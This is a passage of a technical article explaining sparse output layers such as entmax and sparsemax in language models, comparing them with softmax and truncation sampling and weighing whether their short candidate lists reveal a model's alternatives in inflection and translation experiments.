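# Sparse output distributions and what they show of a language model's alternatives

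## Next-token probabilities and what "considering" could mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At each step it gives a probability to every word or piece of a word it could write, and in nearly all models all of these probabilities are above zero, even for absurd continuations. In a sparse output distribution, most of the probabilities are exactly zero, leaving a short list of possible continuations. Researchers working on translation and word inflection built models of this kind in 2019 and argued that the short list makes a model easier to interpret, because it shows which alternatives the model had. Whether this is right depends on how the list is produced and what counts as an alternative.

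### From scores to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or, in some models, a single letter. Developers fix the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes for 23 families of open models. GPT-2 had 50,257 tokens in 2019 and Llama 2 had 32,000 in 2023, while gpt-oss and Llama 4, both from 2025, have a little over 200,000. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 262,000 for Gemma 4.

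The model uses the text so far to compute a row of numbers called the hidden state, which has 2,560 entries in one of the small versions of Gemma 4. The last layer, called the output layer or output head, holds an equally long row of learned weights for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds up the results. The score can be positive or negative. The model computes one for every token at every step, without first narrowing the vocabulary to a few plausible tokens.

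A rule called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability and n is the size of the vocabulary. Take an invented model with only four tokens, at the point where the text reads "She poured the tea into the":

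| Token | Score | exp(score) | Softmax probability | After keeping the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 148.4 | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| mug | 4 | 54.6 | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| river | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| because | −5 | 0.007 | 0.003% | 0 |

The exponential of any number is positive, so softmax cannot produce a zero. Even "because", which makes no sense here, gets a probability of about one in 30,000. A score of −50 would make its probability far smaller, but still above zero. A computer may round a small enough number down to zero, but that is a limit of its arithmetic, not something the model has learned. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to all four would leave the probabilities unchanged. A probability therefore compares a token with the other options, and the total is 100% even when every option is poor.

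The software then uses the probabilities to pick a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case "mug" comes up in about 27 draws out of 100. The software adds the token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats until the software picks a token that means "stop".

When tokens are drawn at random, a rule that never gives any token zero probability can produce senseless ones. Suppose 200,000 senseless tokens each have a probability of one in a hundred million. Together they have a 0.2% chance of being drawn at each step, and the chance of drawing at least one over a 500-token answer is about 63%. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) calls this the "heavy tail" problem. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) describes an odder failure of such a rule in machine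 translation, where an exhaustive search for the most probable output often returns an empty sentence.

The usual remedy for the tail is truncation, which cuts low-probability tokens at generation time and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, as in the last column of the table. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 95%.

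vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, removes forbidden tokens, applies penalties for repetition, and sharpens or flattens the probabilities with a setting called temperature before it truncates the distribution and draws a token. By default, though, the probabilities it reports to users who request them come from the scores before any of these steps, so the report can include a token that had no chance of being drawn.

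The support at a given step is the set of tokens with probability above zero, and the support size is the number of tokens in that set. Under softmax the support is always the whole vocabulary, so it is uninformative. Truncation leaves a smaller set, but someone chooses the cut-off after training. Top-k with k = 50, for example, keeps fifty tokens whether one or five hundred would be suitable. A sparse output layer replaces softmax with a rule that can give exact zeros in both training and generation, so training adjusts the scores with the cut-off already in place. At generation time the software draws from the learned distribution "without any calibration or ad-hoc modification" (*Sparse Text Generation*, 2020). Developers still have some choice, because the main family of such rules, entmax, has a setting α, and they decide how far above 1 (the value that gives softmax) to set it.

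### The claim of 2019

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed entmax for models that turn one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one. They considered dense outputs, in which everything keeps some probability, wasteful, "making models less interpretable" and assigning probability to many implausible outputs. They wrote that their own models "assign nonzero probability to a short list of plausible outputs". They also criticized dense attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input, and made that sparse too. The two proposals can be adopted separately, and only the one about outputs is meant to produce a list of alternatives.

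The paper's opening example is the past participle of "draw". The model had been trained on inflected words in dozens of languages. It received the letters of the verb with tags for "verb", "participle" and "past", and wrote its answer letter by letter. It gave nonzero probability to exactly three answers: "drawed" (66.4%), "drawn" (32.2%) and one other form (1.4%).

The model's most probable answer is wrong, and someone who saw only that answer would learn only that the model had failed. The full list shows that the correct form came second, with about a third of the probability, and that the top answer is the error children make when they treat an irregular verb as regular. It also shows that the model gave zero probability to "drew", which a human learner might well have offered. A softmax model would have given a little probability to "drew", "drawq" and every other string.

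In a second example, from translation, Peters and colleagues gave a model the German sentence "Dies ist ein weiterer Blick auf den Baum des Lebens" and fed it the reference English translation one word at a time, recording the support at each step. At the word for "Blick", the support included "view", "look", "glimpse" and others. Throughout the phrase "the tree of life", it had only one entry. They suggested that translation software could show the support to human translators as auto-completions, with more options where more words would fit.

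Peters and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and the number of tokens that kept some probability, which averaged about 16 out of 17,993 in German-to-English translation. From these small numbers and some sensible examples, they concluded that the supported set of words "often has an intuitive interpretation". The examples only illustrate interpretability, because the researchers did not test whether seeing the lists of supported words helps people understand a model better, or compare the lists with what happens inside the network. They were aware of a similar doubt about attention, since they cite work by Jain and Wallace on the limits of attention weights as explanations.

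### What a model could be "considering"

People who say a model is considering several options may mean quite different things, and the "draw" example makes the differences easy to miss.

The tokens a model is "considering" may mean the tokens it could write next. In a sparse distribution, these are the tokens with nonzero probability, called the support. If the software samples directly from that distribution, it cannot produce a token outside the support at this step. Truncation likewise rules out the tokens it cuts. Both guarantees are exact, but they hold only for one step after one particular text, because a small change in the prompt produces new scores and possibly a new set of tokens.

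They may mean the whole answers the model could still give. With "draw" this means nearly the same thing, because all three answers share their first four letters and differ at the next step, where the support shows all of them. Longer text seldom works like that. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a model has an even chance of answering Canberra or Sydney. At the first step its list might contain only "The", since both answers begin "The capital of Australia is", even though the answer is still undecided. A list might also contain three tokens, such as "The", "It" and "Canberra", that all lead to the same answer.

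Listing all the possible answers in advance is also impractical, because five possible tokens at each of twenty steps make about 95 trillion texts. Peters and colleagues could often do so for their inflection model, but a verb form is only a few letters long and the model usually had little uncertainty about most of them. The next token is even further from the answer in models that write out their reasoning before they reply, as Gemma 4 does in its thinking mode. A list of possible next tokens from the middle of that reasoning shows how the current sentence may continue, perhaps hundreds of tokens before the reply begins.

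Or they may mean options that the model's intermediate layers encode and that affect the outcome, whether or not they could be the next word. For instance, a model writing verse might encode a rhyme word in its hidden state from the start of a line. The rhyme word could then affect the line while being absent from the list, which at each step holds only candidates for the next position.

Conversely, a token's place on the list need not reflect anything like deliberation. The output head scores every token, so a zero means that the token's score fell below a threshold, not that the model left it out of its calculation. The scores are also not independent, because the model computes them all from one hidden state. In the small Gemma 4 model mentioned above, some 262,000 scores come from 2,560 numbers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a known consequence, the "softmax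 bottleneck", which means that an output head this narrow cannot express every possible distribution over the vocabulary. So it seems possible for a token to get onto a list largely because its learned weights resemble those of a better candidate.

A candidate list can thus record the possible next tokens exactly and still miss both the answers the model could go on to give and the options represented inside the network. An experiment on such lists supports conclusions only about whichever of these three it measured, so a good result on next tokens does not establish one for later answers or internal options.

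### Output layers in use in 2026

Softmax is still the convention. Godey and Artzi (October 2026) treat a softmax over the full vocabulary as the standard output head and add a second head that copies tokens from earlier in the text. The second head gives zero probability to any token that has not appeared there, but the model mixes the probabilities from both heads, so the softmax keeps every token above zero.

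The documentation of individual open models is consistent with this. Kadav and colleagues examined seven output heads, six of which are plain softmax heads, including those of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Gemma 4 squeezes the scores into a fixed range before softmax, which if anything keeps the smallest probabilities further from zero. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a linear map followed by softmax. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that unspecified details follow V3, so V4 presumably uses softmax too.

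Descriptions of current models often use the word "sparse", but usually for something other than the output distribution. DeepSeek-V4 has "Compressed Sparse Attention", which limits how much of the earlier text the model draws on at each step. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) and *EntmaxKV* (2026) both apply entmax to attention. A model can have sparse attention throughout and still end in an ordinary softmax. The two smallest versions of Gemma 4 come a little closer to a shortened vocabulary in their "drafter", a small network that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. The drafter's final multiplication covers 4,096 entries instead of 262,000, but the main model's output head still covers the full vocabulary.

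Much less is known about closed models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies no points for basic model information, a category that includes architecture. Google and OpenAI also release open models, but their closed products may use a different output layer, and outsiders cannot rule out a sparse one. There is no public sign of one, however, and a short list of candidate tokens from a widely used model in 2026 is almost certainly a truncated softmax distribution.

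## Theory: how exact zeros arise and what a zero says

A model with a sparse output layer computes scores the same way as one with softmax. The differences are in the loss, which is the number that training tries to minimize, and in the rule that turns scores into probabilities. This rule produces the exact zeros, and their meaning depends largely on the loss.

### A trade-off between score and spread

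Softmax and entmax both solve the same kind of problem. Among all the ways of dividing 100% between the tokens, they pick the one that maximizes

p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₙzₙ + H(p)

The sum of the products is the expected score, the average score of a token drawn from the distribution. It is largest when the top-scoring token has all the probability. H is an entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens have equal shares, so adding it to the expected score favors spreading probability across tokens.

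With the best-known entropy, Claude Shannon's, the solution is softmax. Entmax uses a family that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988:

H(p) = [(p₁ − p₁^α) + … + (pₙ − pₙ^α)] / (α(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this entropy becomes Shannon entropy. At α = 2, it equals half of one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and the solution is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, before the general family was introduced.

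A token gets zero probability when giving it even a small share would raise entropy by less than it lowers the expected score. Under Shannon's entropy, the gain in entropy per unit of probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so every token gets some probability, however low its score. With α above 1, the gain per unit at zero is only 1/(α(α − 1)), which is 0.5 for sparsemax and 1.33 for α = 1.5, so a token with a low enough score gets exactly zero.

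At the maximum, moving a little probability from one token on the list to another must make no difference. So for every token with a positive probability, the score plus the marginal gain in entropy equals the same constant c:

zᵢ + (1 − αpᵢ^(α−1)) / (α(α − 1)) = c

Solving for pᵢ and gathering the constants into one number τ gives the form in which Peters and colleagues state the rule:

pᵢ = [(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α−1))

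The small plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets becomes zero. All tokens at a given step share the same τ, which is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. A token therefore gets exactly zero whenever its score is at or below the cut-off τ/(α − 1). Since the cut-off is the same for every token, the support consists of the k highest-scoring tokens, for some k that depends on the scores.

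### Finding the cut-off

Raising τ lowers every positive probability, so only one value of τ makes the total exactly 1. Bisection can approximate this value by starting with an interval that must contain it, testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the value, and repeating. Sparsemax and 1.5-entmax also have exact methods, which sort the scores and try keeping the top-scoring token, the top two, and so on until the resulting τ gives positive probability to exactly the tokens kept.

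Take four tokens, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and −1.0. For sparsemax, suppose first that only A is on the list. Then τ would be 1.0, but B scores 1.6, so B belongs there too. With A and B on the list, τ is (2.0 + 1.6 − 1)/2 = 1.3. C scores 0.5, below the cut-off, so the search ends. A gets 2.0 − 1.3 = 0.7 and B gets 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3.

For 1.5-entmax, the formula halves the scores to 1.0, 0.8, 0.25 and −0.5, subtracts τ and squares each positive result. If only A and B had nonzero probability, τ would be 0.2, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. C's halved score of 0.25 is just above 0.2, so C also gets a nonzero probability. This raises τ to about 0.201, and C's probability is 0.049², or about 0.002.

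| Rule | A (2.0) | B (1.6) | C (0.5) | D (−1.0) | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.515 | 0.345 | 0.115 | 0.026 | none |
| 1.2-entmax | 0.569 | 0.356 | 0.073 | 0.002 | −2.47 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.639 | 0.359 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |

If C's score were 0.4 instead of 0.5, 1.5-entmax would give it a probability of exactly zero. Its probability would hardly have changed, but a person reading the list would see one fewer alternative.

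The cut-off is never more than 1/(α − 1) below the top score. That distance is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for 1.5-entmax and 5 for 1.2-entmax, and any token further below the top score gets zero, whatever the other scores are. The size of the support has no such limit. If all the scores were equal, every token in the vocabulary would get the same nonzero probability. These sparse rules can produce zeros but don't always, and 1.2-entmax produces none with the scores above.

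The extra computation is modest. In training on one graphics card, Peters and colleagues' German-to-English system processed about 14,500 words a second with softmax, 13,000 with the exact method for 1.5-entmax and 10,500 with bisection.

### The same scores can give lists of different lengths

Temperature divides all the scores by a chosen number before the rule applies. Under softmax this changes only the probabilities, but under entmax it can also change which tokens are possible. At a temperature of 4, the scores in the example become 0.5, 0.4, 0.125 and −0.25, and sparsemax gives (0.492, 0.392, 0.117, 0), so C is possible again. At temperatures above 7.1, D is possible as well. At 0.4, A leads B by a full point and is the only token left. The same model at the same step can therefore give from one to four alternatives, depending on a setting that the user may never see.

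The length also depends on α, though a comparison that holds the scores fixed, like the one in the table, exaggerates how much, because models trained with different values of α learn different scores. Suppose one token follows a certain text 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time. To reproduce those frequencies, a softmax model must score the first token 0.85 points higher than the second, a 1.5-entmax model 0.58 points higher and a sparsemax model 0.40 points higher. In practice, a higher α does tend to give sparser outputs, as Peters and Martins (2021) note in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, but how much sparser has to be measured.

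### The loss that goes with entmax

During training, the model predicts each token of a real text, and the loss measures how bad the prediction was. Softmax models normally use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Entmax models cannot use it because they can give that token a probability of exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token would make the loss infinite.

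Peters and colleagues instead used a Fenchel-Young loss, a type that Blondel, Martins and Niculae study in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019). Entmax chooses the probabilities that maximize the expected score plus the entropy, and the loss is that maximum minus the score of the observed token. In the sparsemax example, the expected score is 1.88 and the entropy is 0.21, so the maximum is 2.09. The loss is 0.09 if A comes next, 0.49 for B, 1.59 for C and 3.09 for D. The losses for C and D are finite even though both tokens had zero probability. With Shannon's entropy in place of Tsallis's, the same formula gives ordinary cross-entropy.

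Training moves the scores in the direction opposite to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each score. For the entmax loss, the gradient is each token's predicted probability minus a target of 1 for the observed token and 0 for the others. If C comes next in the sparsemax example, the gradient is (0.7, 0.3, −1, 0), so training lowers the scores of A and B and raises C's. When a token outside the support occurs, its gradient is always −1, the value that raises a score the most, so the token can return to the support.

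Training can raise the score of an observed token that has zero probability because the loss includes that score as well as the probabilities. Peters and colleagues proved that a small change in the score of a token well below the cut-off leaves every probability unchanged. A loss that depended only on the probabilities would therefore provide no gradient to raise that score, and the token might stay at zero however often it occurred.

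D's entry in the gradient is 0 because D was neither on the list nor the observed token. A softmax model would lower D's score slightly every time another token came next. An entmax model stops lowering it once D is off the list, although the score can still drift as training on other text changes the weights that produce it. The loss therefore does little to separate a token that just missed the list from an absurd one, so scores below the cut-off are a poor guide to how unlikely those tokens are.

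The loss also has a margin, meaning that it falls to exactly zero once the observed token's score exceeds every other score by at least 1/(α − 1). At that same point, the list shrinks to that one token. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a softmax model can always lower its loss a little by becoming more confident. Blondel and colleagues showed that for entropies that are sums of one term per token, such as Shannon's and Tsallis's, the loss has a margin if and only if the rule can produce every sparse distribution.

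### What a zero should mean

Suppose the same context appears many times in training, followed by "cup" 70% of the time and "mug" 30%. Averaged over these occurrences, the gradient for each token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the token's true frequency. The gradient is zero only when the two are equal for every token. The loss is convex in the scores, so it is lowest wherever the gradient is zero, and only the true distribution minimizes it.

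Softmax with cross-entropy has almost the same property, but it cannot exactly match a token whose true frequency is zero. It can only approach zero by driving the token's score towards minus infinity, while entmax can reach zero with finite scores. So in an ideal entmax model, a zero means that the token never occurs in this context in the kind of text the model learned from. The ideal list is the same for any α above 1.

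This claim is about how often people write something, so the listed tokens need not be true or sensible. If people often write "Sydney" where the capital of Australia should be, "Sydney" belongs on the ideal list.

There may also be few true zeros, meaning tokens that never follow a given text. Real text contains typing errors, quoted gibberish and sudden changes of language, so almost any token might follow almost any text, if very rarely. If no token has a true frequency of exactly zero, the ideal entmax model would give every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability at every step. A model would then produce a short list of possible tokens only because it falls short of the ideal, perhaps in a useful way.

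### Why a trained model can rule out tokens that do occur

Limited data is one reason a possible token can get a probability of exactly zero. A token that follows a certain context once in a thousand times has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 examples of that context. If it never appears, the best fit to those examples gives it a probability of zero. Most long stretches of text occur only once in the training data, so a model that memorized them could reach a loss of zero by giving all the probability to a single token at each step. Whether a model keeps reasonable alternatives depends on how it generalizes from similar contexts.

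Another reason is that wrongly giving a rare token zero costs very little. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the rarer one occurs 0.1% of the time. The commoner token's lead in score determines what the model predicts:

| | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead that gives the rarer token its correct 0.1% | 6.91 | 1.94 | 0.998 |
| Lead at which the rarer token reaches zero | never | 2 | 1 |
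| Increase in average loss at that point | no limit | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |

For sparsemax, an error of 0.002 in the lead is enough to remove the rarer token, which raises the average loss by one millionth. In a softmax model, merely halving the token's probability would raise the loss by 0.0002. The two losses are not strictly comparable, but cross-entropy rises more and more steeply as a token's probability wrongly approaches zero, whereas the entmax loss barely rises when a rare token is wrongly removed. Of the two sparse rules, 1.5-entmax provides the stronger incentive to keep rare tokens.

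Statisticians have studied the same issue in judging forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares several such rules as losses for language models. The logarithmic score, which corresponds to cross-entropy, is minus infinity when an event occurs that the forecast gave zero probability. The Brier score, which uses squared differences between forecast and outcome, is bounded.

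Their example has 100 possible outcomes, one with a probability of 90.1% and the other 99 with 0.1% each. A forecast that assigns all the probability to the most likely outcome has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity. Its expected Brier score is 0.8020, only slightly below the correct forecast's 0.8119, even though it assigns zero probability to 99 outcomes that together happen about one time in ten. Shao and colleagues found that models trained with bounded scores could in practice fail to learn such small target probabilities, and they added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability fell too low.

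Blondel and colleagues derive the sparsemax loss and the Brier score from the same entropy. Unlike the Brier score, the sparsemax loss depends on the tokens' scores as well as their probabilities, so it keeps growing as an observed token's score falls further below the cut-off. If C's score in the example were −9 instead of 0.5, its probability would still be zero, but its loss would be 11.09 instead of 1.59. A serious mistake therefore still produces a large loss, while removing a rare token carries almost no penalty.

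Label smoothing offers a check on this reasoning. To discourage overconfidence, it trains the model towards a target that mixes the observed token with a small equal share for every token in the vocabulary. The usual version penalizes a measure of distance from equal shares that becomes infinite when the model gives any token zero probability, so Peters and Martins devised a version based on the entmax loss. Its target contains no zeros, so a model that matched it exactly would have none either. Their trained models still remained sparse. The equal shares are tiny (with 32,000 tokens and a total of 10% to share out, each gets about one part in 320,000), and the loss barely increases when the model gives tokens zero instead.

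Some also defend a mild penalty for zeros. Shao and colleagues cite Reinhard Selten's criticism that the logarithmic score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If the loss becomes enormous whenever the text contains a typing error that the model gave almost no probability, the model has to reserve probability for typing errors, which partly explains the heavy tail of softmax. Ignoring one-in-a-million events may help a model generate clean text, but it is a serious weakness for someone who reads the list to learn what the model has ruled out, since that person may be looking for rare events.

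A finite penalty can still be heavy, though. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a proper scoring rule for estimates of very small probabilities. The penalty stays finite when the estimate is exactly zero, but it is heavier for underestimates than for overestimates, by an adjustable amount. The rule is meant for evaluation, and entmax training has no such asymmetry.

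### Learned and imposed cut-offs

At a single step, the lists that truncation leaves can look just like those from entmax. Besides top-k and nucleus sampling, developers can use min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Applied to the worked example, with the cuts made after any change of temperature, the rules give:

| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 4 |
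|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | A 0.599, B 0.401 | A 0.525, B 0.475 |
| Nucleus, 95% | A 0.528, B 0.354, C 0.118 | all four |
| Min-p, one tenth | A 0.528, B 0.354, C 0.118 | all four |
| 1.5-entmax | A 0.639, B 0.359, C 0.002 | all four |
| Sparsemax | A 0.700, B 0.300 | A 0.492, B 0.392, C 0.117 |

Every rule in the table keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and all except top-k let k vary with the context. Min-p is the most similar to entmax. With a minimum of one tenth of the top probability, min-p cuts every token more than 2.3 points below the top score, since e^2.3 is about 10. That distance is the same in every context, while entmax's cut-off moves closer to the top score when there are more strong candidates. If ten tokens tied for the top score, 1.5-entmax would drop any token more than 0.63 points below them.

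*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* derives several of these rules from one problem, which is to maximize the expected score minus a penalty, subject to any restrictions on which tokens are allowed. With no penalty, the solution is always to take the top token. With negative Shannon entropy as the penalty, the solution is softmax, with the penalty's weight as the temperature. Top-k and nucleus sampling keep that penalty but forbid all tokens outside the chosen set. Sparsemax needs no restriction to produce zeros, because its penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, already allows them.

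The same derivation makes it possible to apply sparsemax to any model's scores at generation time, including those of a model trained with softmax. The cut-off is then no more learned than top-k's, and it can do more damage. Suppose a softmax model correctly gives two tokens 90% and 10%. The first token's score leads by 2.2, which exceeds sparsemax's margin of 1, so sparsemax would give the second token zero. In a choice between two tokens, it would remove any alternative with a softmax probability below 27%. A sparsemax model trained on the same text would have learned a lead of 0.8 and kept the 10%.

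A softmax model's low probabilities could reflect rare events or the model's errors, and truncation's effect on real possibilities depends on which they reflect. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) traces some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck, the limit set by a narrow output head. If the errors are small enough, cutting every token below a suitable probability threshold guarantees that each remaining token has a true probability above zero, but it also removes some tokens that do occur.

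The paper then gives a test that needs no threshold. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient with respect to the hidden state must be zero. This yields one equation relating the true distribution to the predicted one for each entry of the hidden state. The vocabulary is many times larger than the few thousand equations, so many distributions satisfy them all. If every one of these distributions gives a token a probability above zero, that token must be in the true support. A sampling method based on this test can keep one token and reject another that the model gave a higher probability. Softmax probabilities therefore do not reliably show, even by their ranking, which tokens are really possible. Top-k, nucleus sampling, min-p and entmax cannot correct for this, because each cuts tokens strictly in order of score.

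Changing to entmax does not remove the bottleneck. The gradient of its loss has the same form, prediction minus observation, so the same argument yields the same number of equations. Even with unlimited training data and its loss at the minimum, an entmax model with a narrow output head could give zero probability to tokens that occur. For a zero to mean "never", the model must be able to set its scores freely and have enough text to learn them from.

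With a learned cut-off, the model's probabilities are fitted to the data with the zeros already in place. Truncation takes probabilities that were fitted without a cut, sets some to zero, and scales up the rest. In the example, nucleus sampling raises A from 0.515 to 0.528 only because other tokens were removed. A learned cut-off also lets training influence how many tokens are kept in each context, whereas a truncation rule applies one setting throughout. Learning the cut-off does not guarantee that the model keeps the right tokens, and only a test on fresh text can check whether it does.

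Entmax also removes information about how unlikely the excluded tokens were. If truncation removes a token from a softmax model's distribution, someone with access to the full output can still check whether its probability was one in a hundred or one in a billion. An entmax model's output doesn't show this difference, because every excluded token has a probability of exactly zero.

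## Training experiments with few right answers: inflection, pronunciation and translation

Researchers first trained sparse output layers on tasks where each input has one right answer or a limited number of them. In word inflection, the models usually gave all their probability to a single answer. In translation, they gave nonzero probability to about one token in a thousand at each step, but one common training setting could make that number a hundred times larger.

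### Complete lists of answers in word inflection

Peters and colleagues took their inflection data from a 2018 competition that counted only exact matches as correct. They trained some models on about 10,000 examples in each of 86 languages, and others on about 1,000 in each of 102. Each model learned all of its languages at once. The models were LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformers behind today's language models.

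The researchers varied the output rule and the attention rule separately, which isolates the effect of the output layer. With ordinary softmax attention and the larger data set, accuracy was 93.2% with softmax outputs, 94.4% with 1.5-entmax and 94.6% with sparsemax. With less data, it was 82.6% with softmax outputs and about 85% with either sparse rule. Changing the attention rule made less difference.

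The software used beam search with a width of five to find a model's most probable answer. This search keeps the five most probable unfinished answers, extends each by every possible letter, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats until the answers are complete. It normally isn't guaranteed to find the most probable answer, because it may drop the beginning of that answer early.

With a sparse output layer, the search can sometimes prove that it missed no possible answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its letters, so when a letter has zero probability, every answer that continues from it does too. If no more than five unfinished answers have nonzero probability at any step, the search never drops a possible one. The answers it finishes with are then all the answers the model can give, and their probabilities add up to 100%. Peters and colleagues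 call this a certificate. The most probable answer can still be wrong, as with "draw", where the search proved that the model gave the highest probability to "drawed".

The best model gave all its probability to one answer in 81% of validation cases (examples held back from training) with the larger data set, and in 66% with the smaller one. Beam search came with a certificate that its list of answers was complete in 87% and 79% of cases. That leaves only about 6% of cases with more data, and 13% with less, where the complete list had two or more answers, as with "draw". In the cases without a certificate, the search had to drop some candidates, so its list may have been incomplete.

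The task explains much of this concentration. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, trained ordinary softmax transformers on inflection in 90 languages and used an exact search to find each model's most probable answer. The search always extends the most probable unfinished answer. Adding a letter can never raise an answer's probability, so the first answer completed is certain to be the most probable. Taking the most probable letter at each step missed that answer in only 0.7% of cases, and beam search with a beam of ten never missed it.

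A softmax model can therefore also produce a provably best answer on this task, but not a complete list of possible answers, because it gives some probability to every string of letters.

### Reading the remaining alternatives

Peters and Martins (2019), in *IT–IST at the SIGMORPHON 2019 Shared Task*, made the most detailed attempt to interpret such lists. For each of 100 language pairs, they trained sparsemax models on roughly 10,000 examples from a well-documented language and 100 from a related target language. The models averaged about 50% accuracy and placed second and third in the competition.

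One model learned Azeri with the help of Turkish. In 79 of 100 development cases, it gave nonzero probability to only one answer. The researchers found a plausible linguistic reason for the ambiguity in each of the other 21. In 13, the answers differed in how they treated consonants such as "k" and "q", which follow slightly different rules in the two languages. In two more, the answers differed in the vowels of the future ending. For the future of "içmek" (to drink), the model gave nonzero probability to four forms, which differed only in whether each of two vowels was "e" or "ə". It gave "içecek", which follows the Turkish pattern, a higher probability than the correct "içəcək".

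This is useful for debugging because it shows that the model had carried a Turkish rule over into Azeri. Peters and Martins argued that such an analysis is impossible with dense models, where real ambiguities cannot be separated from the long tail of implausible answers. That seems too strong, since someone reading the top few answers of a softmax model would probably notice the same vowels, although they would have no natural place to stop reading.

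They also trained models on English, German and Turkish words without the grammatical tags, so that any inflected form of a word would be correct. For the English verb "jitter", the candidates were exactly the verb's four forms, "jitter", "jitters", "jittered" and "jittering". Irregular verbs often had a few extra candidates, and misspellings sometimes appeared. For the German noun "Nadelbaum" (conifer), the candidates included three plausible plurals, of which only "Nadelbäume" is right. The candidates for German words rarely included every form, and Turkish words have too many forms for the search to hold.

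Across the 100 language pairs, accuracy was higher where the model more often left only one possible answer. Peters and Martins concluded that the models "know what they know". But the comparison is between languages, and a language with simple rules could produce both high accuracy and many single answers, so it does not show that, within one language, the model is more likely to be right about a word when it leaves only one possible answer.

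The papers on inflection, pronunciation and translation all based their case for interpretability on examples like these. Peters and Martins interpreted the Azeri examples themselves, partly using their prior knowledge of Turkish. None of the experiments measured whether seeing the lists helped people understand a model or predict its errors.

### Pronunciation

Turning a written word into speech sounds is a similar task, since a word usually has one accepted pronunciation. Peters and Martins (2020), in *DeepSPIN at SIGMORPHON 2020*, were the first to apply entmax to this task, training on 3,600 words in each of 15 languages. Their sparse models got 14.2% to 14.5% of words wrong, against 16.8% for the competition's best baseline. The baselines also differed in other ways, such as learning each language separately.

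A year later, Peters and Martins ran a cleaner comparison on the same data. Softmax models got 18.1% of words wrong, 1.5-entmax models 15.3% and sparsemax models 15.1%. Label smoothing reduced the error rates to 15.6% with softmax and 14.2% with either sparse rule. These results support using sparse layers to get more accurate models from little data, but error rates don't show which alternatives the models kept.

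### Short lists in translation

Translation is a harder test of a short list of alternatives, because most sentences have many acceptable translations and the vocabulary is far larger than an alphabet. Peters and colleagues trained models to translate in both directions between English and each of three languages: German, Japanese and Romanian. The data ranged from about 200,000 sentence pairs for German to 612,000 for Romanian. They scored the results with BLEU, which automatically measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Using 1.5-entmax for both attention and outputs gave the best score in all six directions, usually beating softmax by half a point to a point. Sparsemax often did worse than softmax.

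In German-to-English translation, the average support was 16.13 tokens out of 17,993 with 1.5-entmax and 7.55 with sparsemax. These averages hide a lot of variation between steps. If half the steps had only one possible token, the other half would need to average about 31 to give a mean of 16.

In the earlier example sentence, the model assigns probability to only one token at each step of "the tree of life", but to several, such as "view", "look" and "glimpse", when it translates "Blick". Where several steps in a row have only one possible token, the proposed auto-completion tool could offer a translator several words at once. Peters and colleagues did not test it with translators.

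Another experiment varied α for the output layer while holding attention fixed. German-to-English accuracy peaked at an α of about 1.33. Developers would naturally tune α for accuracy, but doing so also changes how readily the model assigns zero probability, without regard to how long a list of alternatives would be useful to a reader.

### Label smoothing can lengthen the list a hundredfold

Peters and Martins repeated the translation experiments in 2021 with transformers. They measured the support while feeding each model the reference translation, so the figures describe predictions made after correct text. Without label smoothing, 1.5-entmax kept between 0.07% and 0.12% of the vocabulary on average. For German to English, the average was 0.09%, or about 16 tokens, almost the same as in the older LSTM.

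They then trained the same models with label smoothing, which spreads a share of the training target (0.01 or 0.1) evenly over the whole vocabulary. Developers commonly use 0.1 for softmax transformers.

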